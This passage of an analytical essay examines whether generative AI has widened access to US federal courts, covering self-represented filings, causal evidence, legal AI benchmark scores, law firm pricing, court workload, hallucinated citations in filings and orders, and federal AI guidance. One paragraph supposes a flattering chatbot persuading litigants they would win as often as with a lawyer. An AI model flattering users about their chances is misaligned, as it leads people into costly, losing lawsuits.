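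Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while a person who sues alone spends effort worth $1,000 and wins a tenth of the time. For a claim worth *v* dollars, the average gain is 0.5*v* − 5,000 with a lawyer and 0.1*v* − 1,000 without one. Both are zero when the claim is worth $10,000. Nobody sues over a smaller claim, and hiring a lawyer is the better choice for a larger one.

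If AI cuts the cost of the effort to $200, suing alone becomes worthwhile once the claim reaches $2,000, and it is better than hiring a lawyer for claims up to $12,000.

| Value of the claim (invented) | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | Does nothing | Sues alone |
| $10,000 to $12,000 | Hires a lawyer | Sues alone |
| Over $12,000 | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer |

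Someone with an $11,000 claim would have gained $500 on average by hiring a lawyer. They now gain $900 on average by suing alone, even though their chance of winning has dropped from a half to a tenth. People without lawyers can therefore be better off even if few of them win, at least before counting the costs to opponents and courts.

This conclusion depends on people knowing their chances. If a flattering chatbot persuades them that they would win as often as a lawyer, they will never hire one and will sue over anything worth more than $400. They will lose money on average on claims between $400 and $2,000.

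Another assumption in the model is that the client pays the lawyer win or lose. This fits smaller claims best, because some lawyers will work for a share of the winnings in disputes worth about $50,000 or more, as Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) notes in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*.

Making drafting easier should matter less where drafting was never much of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts than in federal ones because state rules are simpler, but the small-claims result suggests that this will not hold everywhere.

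It is hard to tell how many of the new plaintiffs would have done nothing before AI and how many would have hired a lawyer. In the 89 districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose by 21 percent between 2022 and 2025 but remained 3 percent below their 2019 level. Lawyers have not lost plaintiffs on a large scale, but some people may have dropped their lawyers while others hired one.

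### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy write that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect". Everybody got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. They rely on timing instead. The share was steady for two decades and then rose in nearly every state at once, which they find hard to explain without AI. This makes a local cause unlikely, but it doesn't rule out other national causes, such as a recession or a change in federal policy.

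The Georgetown critique proposes two such causes, one of which is economic distress. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more borrowers fell behind. Borrowers who fall behind get sued and cannot pay lawyers. This explanation only partly fits the federal figures, because debt lawsuits produce defendants without lawyers, and the number of those defendants fell. But a plaintiff can also be too poor to hire a lawyer, and a homeowner behind on the mortgage may sue to stop a foreclosure.

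The Great Recession, which began in late 2007, gives some idea of how much economic hardship can increase self-representation. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42 percent rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, using figures from the courts' administrative office, told Law360 Pulse that the rise from 2007 to 2013 was nearly 13 percent. Even the larger figure is only about half the 86 percent growth that Zhang and colleagues found between 2022 and 2025.

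The other proposed cause is weaker federal enforcement. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation. People whom these agencies might have protected may have sued for themselves instead. Weaker enforcement cannot explain the rise to 14.5 percent, which had happened by September 2024, before the new administration took office, but it could explain some of the later increase.

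Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI and can miss AI text that someone has reworded. Shah and Levy found only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare in general. It is weaker evidence for self-represented immigrants, because the archive contains few complaints by people without lawyers. Missed AI text would make Shah and Levy's estimate too low.

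Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. They compared the self-represented share in ordinary civil cases with the share in prisoners' petitions in the same districts. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases should affect both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that effect. By 2025 the share in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions. The gap was already shifting slowly before ChatGPT, and after adjusting for that trend, the relative rise is 5.7 points.

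This does not rule out economic causes. Prisoners have no jobs to lose and rarely have mortgages to fall behind on, so hard times should affect ordinary plaintiffs more, which is the pattern AI would also produce. Weaker consumer protection would have the same effect. The relative increase jumped from 1.5 points in fiscal 2024 to 6.6 in 2025, the year federal enforcement changed. ChatGPT use also grew quickly that year, so the jump fits both explanations.

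Prisoners are also an awkward comparison because more than 90 percent of them already had no lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with odds instead of percentages, which partly corrects for this, and still found a large increase in 2025. They leave the exact cause open. Policy can also raise the share of people without lawyers. In their data, the self-represented share of immigration cases rose by 17 points between 2022 and 2025, largely because detained immigrants were petitioning for release during an enforcement surge.

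AI probably accounts for a good part of the growth, given the timing, the text of the complaints and the Vermont petitions, but how large a part is uncertain. On Cohen-Sasson's averages, growth over the earlier level makes up about 35 percent of self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release, yet his score detects AI-like drafting in a net 9.8 percent of complaints. If AI caused all of the growth, most of the people it brought to court filed complaints in which his score did not detect AI. That is possible, because someone can ask a chatbot whether they have a case and then write the complaint themselves, but there may also be other causes. Tashea says the important question is whether AI is driving lawsuits that would otherwise not exist, and that "no one has been able to answer" it.

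### Being heard and getting a remedy

Even if AI caused all the new lawsuits, the people who filed them did not necessarily obtain a remedy. Cohen-Sasson found growth in filing, and he says AI has expanded "access to drafting". Access to justice also includes a fair resolution. Roberts's argument started from relief that only a court can grant, which plaintiffs do not get if a judge dismisses their case.

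Cohen-Sasson nevertheless argues that being heard has value in itself. Researchers on procedural justice have long held that people care about taking part and being treated as someone whose grievance counts, whether or not they win. On this view, a person whose claim fails in court is better off than one who could never bring a claim.

These plaintiffs may not get much of a hearing. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, about 37 percent of the AI-like complaints ended in dismissal before the defendant had answered. The ruling may still be worth something to those plaintiffs if it explains what was wrong, and more so if they can correct the complaint and try again.

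Even if being heard has no value in itself, more people succeed when more people sue and the success rate holds steady. In Shah and Levy's data, quarterly settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900, and some of those plaintiffs would probably have got nothing without a cheap way to draft a complaint. Cohen-Sasson compares people who filed with AI to people who filed without it, which does not account for the gain to people who would not have filed without AI.

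## Has AI made legal research and court work cheaper and faster?

Roberts wrote that legal research "may soon be unimaginable" without AI. This forecast about lawyers' habits looks sound. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI use had become more common in law, partly because companies had built it into legal research tools. Lawyers can now use AI without opening a chatbot. But they can use AI more without saving much time or money, and the savings depend on how often someone has to correct the results.

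### How reliable AI is at legal work

Butterick was reluctant to put "AI" and "access to key information" in the same sentence. He argued that language models produce plausible text that is only sometimes true, and that they could draw only on their training data. If the United States legalized marijuana next week, he said, every AI system would give outdated answers until its maker retrained it. The second argument is weaker now, because a tool can retrieve current documents before it answers, as Alaska's probate chatbot does. The first is still a fair worry, and tests of legal AI give some idea of how often these tools are wrong.

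Zhang and colleagues collected the best published scores on several tests, including three that the testing company Vals AI tracks.

| Test | What the score counts | Earlier best | Best in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Correct answers to legal reasoning questions | About 64% (early 2023) | 89% |
| Legal Research Bench | Research tasks with every requirement met | 48% (July 2026) | 55% |
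| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Longer legal tasks with every requirement met | About 7% (May 2026) | 25% |

The benchmark belongs to Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, but Vals AI ran the October evaluation. The leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks, although the best score had more than tripled in five months.

Most of the work can be right even when the pass rate is this low. In a separate run of the same benchmark, covering 1,251 matters in 24 areas of law, the best general-purpose model met about 83 percent of the individual requirements. If a task had ten requirements and the model had an independent 83 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 16 percent of the time. A mostly correct memo may still be useful to a senior lawyer, but a person who cannot tell which part is wrong needs all of it to be right.

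The scores also combine different kinds of failure. A model can fail a research task by missing an important case or by inventing one, so the 45 percent failure rate on Legal Research Bench is not a hallucination rate.

Three tests from micro1, which employs Zhang and colleagues, gave similar results. The best models earned 50 to 58 percent of the available credit for reviewing contracts, negotiating them and reasoning through long legal matters, but none completed a long matter in full.

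These tests measure the quality of finished work, not how much time AI saves. Experiments in other occupations, including writing, customer service and consulting, have found that AI makes people more productive, and Shah and Levy note that less skilled workers often gain the most. Legal research differs from much of that work because a lawyer has to check every citation before signing a brief.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research task takes five hours by hand and checking an AI draft takes two. If every draft is good, the lawyer saves three hours per task. If 45 percent of drafts fail and the lawyer has to start again by hand each time, the average saving falls to 45 minutes. If 75 percent fail, the lawyer loses 45 minutes on average. This example is too pessimistic, since a draft that fails on one point is rarely useless, but it shows why a tool that writes in seconds can still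 save little time.

### Do clients pay less?

Clients of the largest firms are paying more. Revenue at the 100 highest-grossing US law firms rose 13 percent in 2025. The hours they billed barely changed, rising 0.1 percent at the 50 of them that reported hours to Thomson Reuters, while hourly rates rose by about 9 percent. (The figures do not add up exactly because revenue also includes foreign offices and work not billed by the hour.)

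Zhang and colleagues explain why the most expensive law firms may raise their prices if AI makes legal expertise cheaper. A premium firm has some clients who would leave for a cheaper firm if it could do the job, and others who will pay almost anything for a trusted name in a dangerous lawsuit. To keep the first group, the firm has to hold its price down. If AI makes cheaper firms good enough for those clients, the premium firm may profit more by letting them go and raising its price for the rest.

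In an invented example, a firm's costs are $400 an hour. It could sell ten hours of high-stakes work at up to $1,000 an hour and twenty hours of routine work at up to $800 an hour, but it must charge everyone the same rate.

| | Profit if it keeps all the work | Profit if it keeps only high-stakes work | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $12,000, at $800 an hour | $6,000, at $1,000 an hour | $800 |
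| After AI lets rivals do routine work for $500 | $3,000, at $500 an hour | $6,000, at $1,000 an hour | $1,000 |

Competition has halved the firm's profit, yet its price has gone up. Clients with routine work save money by using another firm. Zhang and colleagues draw here on earlier research about brand-name drugs that compete with generics.

The average rate can also rise without any client paying more. If a firm already charges less for routine work, losing that work raises its average.

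Some of the 2025 figures fit this account. Midsize firms billed about 5 percent more hours in the second half of the year, and Thomson Reuters describes companies moving routine matters from firms that charge more than $1,000 an hour to firms that charge roughly $600. But companies were doing this long before ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know how much AI has added. AI can also work against this shift, because a premium firm that uses it well has lower costs and more reason to compete for routine work.

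Clients may limit the savings, since some forbid their lawyers to use AI on certain matters, often out of concern for confidentiality. If they are strictest about their most valuable matters, premium firms have less to gain from AI than their cheaper rivals. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, but they did find a modest link between stronger reported AI use and lower revenue per lawyer. Among 41 large firms, the group with the strongest reported use averaged $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the group with the weakest.

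Companies could instead use AI to do the work themselves, but there is little sign of this in hiring. The share of lawyers employed in the private sector who worked outside law firms rose only from 28.7 percent in 2019 to 29.0 percent in 2024.

Savings would reach the people Roberts wrote about through small practices, legal aid or the tools they use themselves, since they do not hire firms that charge $1,000 an hour. In 2025, household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12 percent above its earlier trend, but much of that rise had happened by 2021, before ChatGPT was released. People have evidently not stopped paying lawyers, but because the adjustment removes price changes, the figure cannot show whether lawyers have become more affordable.

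### More work for judges

Faster drafting can create more work for opposing parties and judges. If a chatbot cuts the time to write a motion from a day to an hour, a litigant may file several. The opponent must then respond to each, and the judge must read both sides and rule. Federal judges must also read papers from self-represented people generously, looking for a valid claim beneath technical mistakes, so a long, fluent filing with little in it can take up much of their time.

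Shah and Levy measured this activity by counting docket entries, the recorded events in a case, over each case's first 180 days. Their data come from 54 of the 94 federal district courts. Those 54 handle about 80 percent of self-represented cases other than prisoners' petitions. By the second quarter of 2025, such cases produced 158 percent more entries per court than before ChatGPT's release.

| Entries in the first 180 days | Before ChatGPT | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
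|---|---|---|---|
| Per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Per self-represented case, "simple" categories | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Per self-represented case, "complex" categories | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |

Most of the 158 percent rise in entries per court comes from growth in the number of self-represented cases. If the number of entries per case had stayed the same, entries per court would still have risen by about 87 percent. The rest of the rise comes from more entries per case.

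Cases with lawyers also became busier, possibly because lawyers are using AI to write more. A change in how clerks record events could also have raised the counts for everyone. But that change would probably have affected self-represented cases in complex categories, such as patents and insurance, and those hardly changed.

A one-line scheduling notice and a 40-page motion each count as one entry, so the workload may have grown by more or less than the number of entries.

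Despite the extra activity, cases take about as long as before. The share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days is within its 2015–2019 range, and the results are similar at 90 days and a year. Judges and clerks may be handling the extra work, perhaps by spending less time on each filing, or many of the new entries may need little attention. Delays could still appear later, because most of the increase in entries came in 2025 and the data end that December. Courts cannot add judges themselves, since Congress sets the number and last expanded it substantially in 1990.

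Shah and Levy also worry about government agencies. Many of the fastest-growing kinds of case are against the federal government. They argue that AI has cut the cost of suing an agency but not the agency's cost of responding. Agencies could also use AI, but they would still need lawyers to check what it wrote.

### "Indisputably"

Roberts wrote that many AI applications "indisputably assist" the courts in reaching the just, speedy and inexpensive results that Rule 1 calls for. Butterick said that a teacher of legal writing would mark this as too conclusory. "Where are the examples and evidence?" he asked. He also doubted that any claim about a technology so new to the market could be indisputable.

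Roberts claimed only that many applications help, which could be true even if AI as a whole made the courts busier. Federal court employees have been trying AI on routine administrative tasks, and Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) found them cautiously optimistic about efficiency and lower costs. Their optimism does not show that AI has saved time or money. The best measurements, from Shah and Levy, show more activity in each case and no gain in speed.

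### Butterick's two forecasts

Butterick made two predictions of his own. One was that AI-assisted filings mixing truth, half-truth and falsehood would flood the courts. He compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. He expected courts with small budgets to suffer most, because they would adopt AI to save money and then spend the savings dealing with other people's use of it.

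Filings have risen, as Butterick predicted, and the courts have kept functioning. He expected lawyers to cause much of the increase, but Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases account for 59 percent of the growth in civil cases other than prisoners' petitions. It is harder to tell whether the filings are as false as he feared. Judges dismiss self-represented cases only slightly more often than before, but dismissal rates are a poor measure of false filings, because a judge can dismiss an honest complaint and let a case with a false citation continue.

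No official count of false citations exists. In its letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office said it knew "anecdotally" of judges taking action over AI in filings but did not track such cases nationally. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, maintains a database called AI Hallucination Cases, but it can include only errors that somebody noticed and wrote about, so it cannot show what share of filings contain false citations. Federal judges are nonetheless concerned about misuse of AI, which was among the hottest topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

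Butterick's other prediction was that within three years, or by about the end of 2026, a published court decision would include an invented citation that every human check had missed. Later readers would trust the decision, and the invented case could gradually become real law without anyone acting in bad faith.

AI errors have reached court orders. In October 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing factual errors. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) lists misidentified people and incorrect quotations of state law among the errors. A misquoted law in a court order can mislead later readers much as an invented case would. Both judges said the drafts had skipped the usual review, so these orders show what happens without human checks, whereas Butterick expected the checks themselves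 to fail.

Butterick later added to his commentary an order that described a near miss. Its writer had found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up to learn more and discovered that they did not exist. "That's scary", the order reads. Looking them up prevented the outcome Butterick had predicted. A single failure in any court, including a state court, is enough to fulfil his prediction, so the two federal orders are only a minimum count of AI errors in rulings.

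### What federal courts allow

Federal judges may use AI. On 31 July 2025, a task force of judges and court staff sent interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary. By the Administrative Office's account, it allows people to use AI tools and experiment with them, and consists of cautions and recommendations:

- Do not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- Take extreme care when using AI on new legal questions.
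- Review and independently verify everything that AI produces.
- Consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.

The guidance also encourages each court to define which tasks its staff may use approved tools for. Shah and Levy write that interim guidance from 2024 prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI, but the Administrative Office's letter describes no such ban. One of their proposals for coping with the extra cases is to let judges use AI, which the guidance already allows if the judge makes the decision and checks the text.

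The main control on people who file court papers is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates ChatGPT. Anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a self-represented person, vouches that existing law or a reasonable argument supports it, and a judge can penalize someone who signs carelessly. Some judges have added their own orders about AI. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to, but Judge Leonie Brinkema warned in June 2026 that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, asked the national rules committee to add wording on generative AI to Rule 11 so that fewer judges would feel the need for separate orders.

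The stalled rulemaking concerns a proposed evidence rule, Rule 707, which would require AI output offered at trial without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a face recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" but does not know how the system works.

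The committee published a draft in August 2025. Some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for now. It was also considering the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026).

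In September 2026 the rule was still under consideration, along with a possible rule on deepfakes, according to a committee report to the Judicial Conference (2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary. Law360 attributes the deadlock partly to concerns about the burden on litigators and to disagreement over how to define AI.

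The revised draft of Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result. That could protect a tenant or debtor without a lawyer from an opponent's untested software, but few people who cannot afford a lawyer could pay an expert to defend their own AI evidence.
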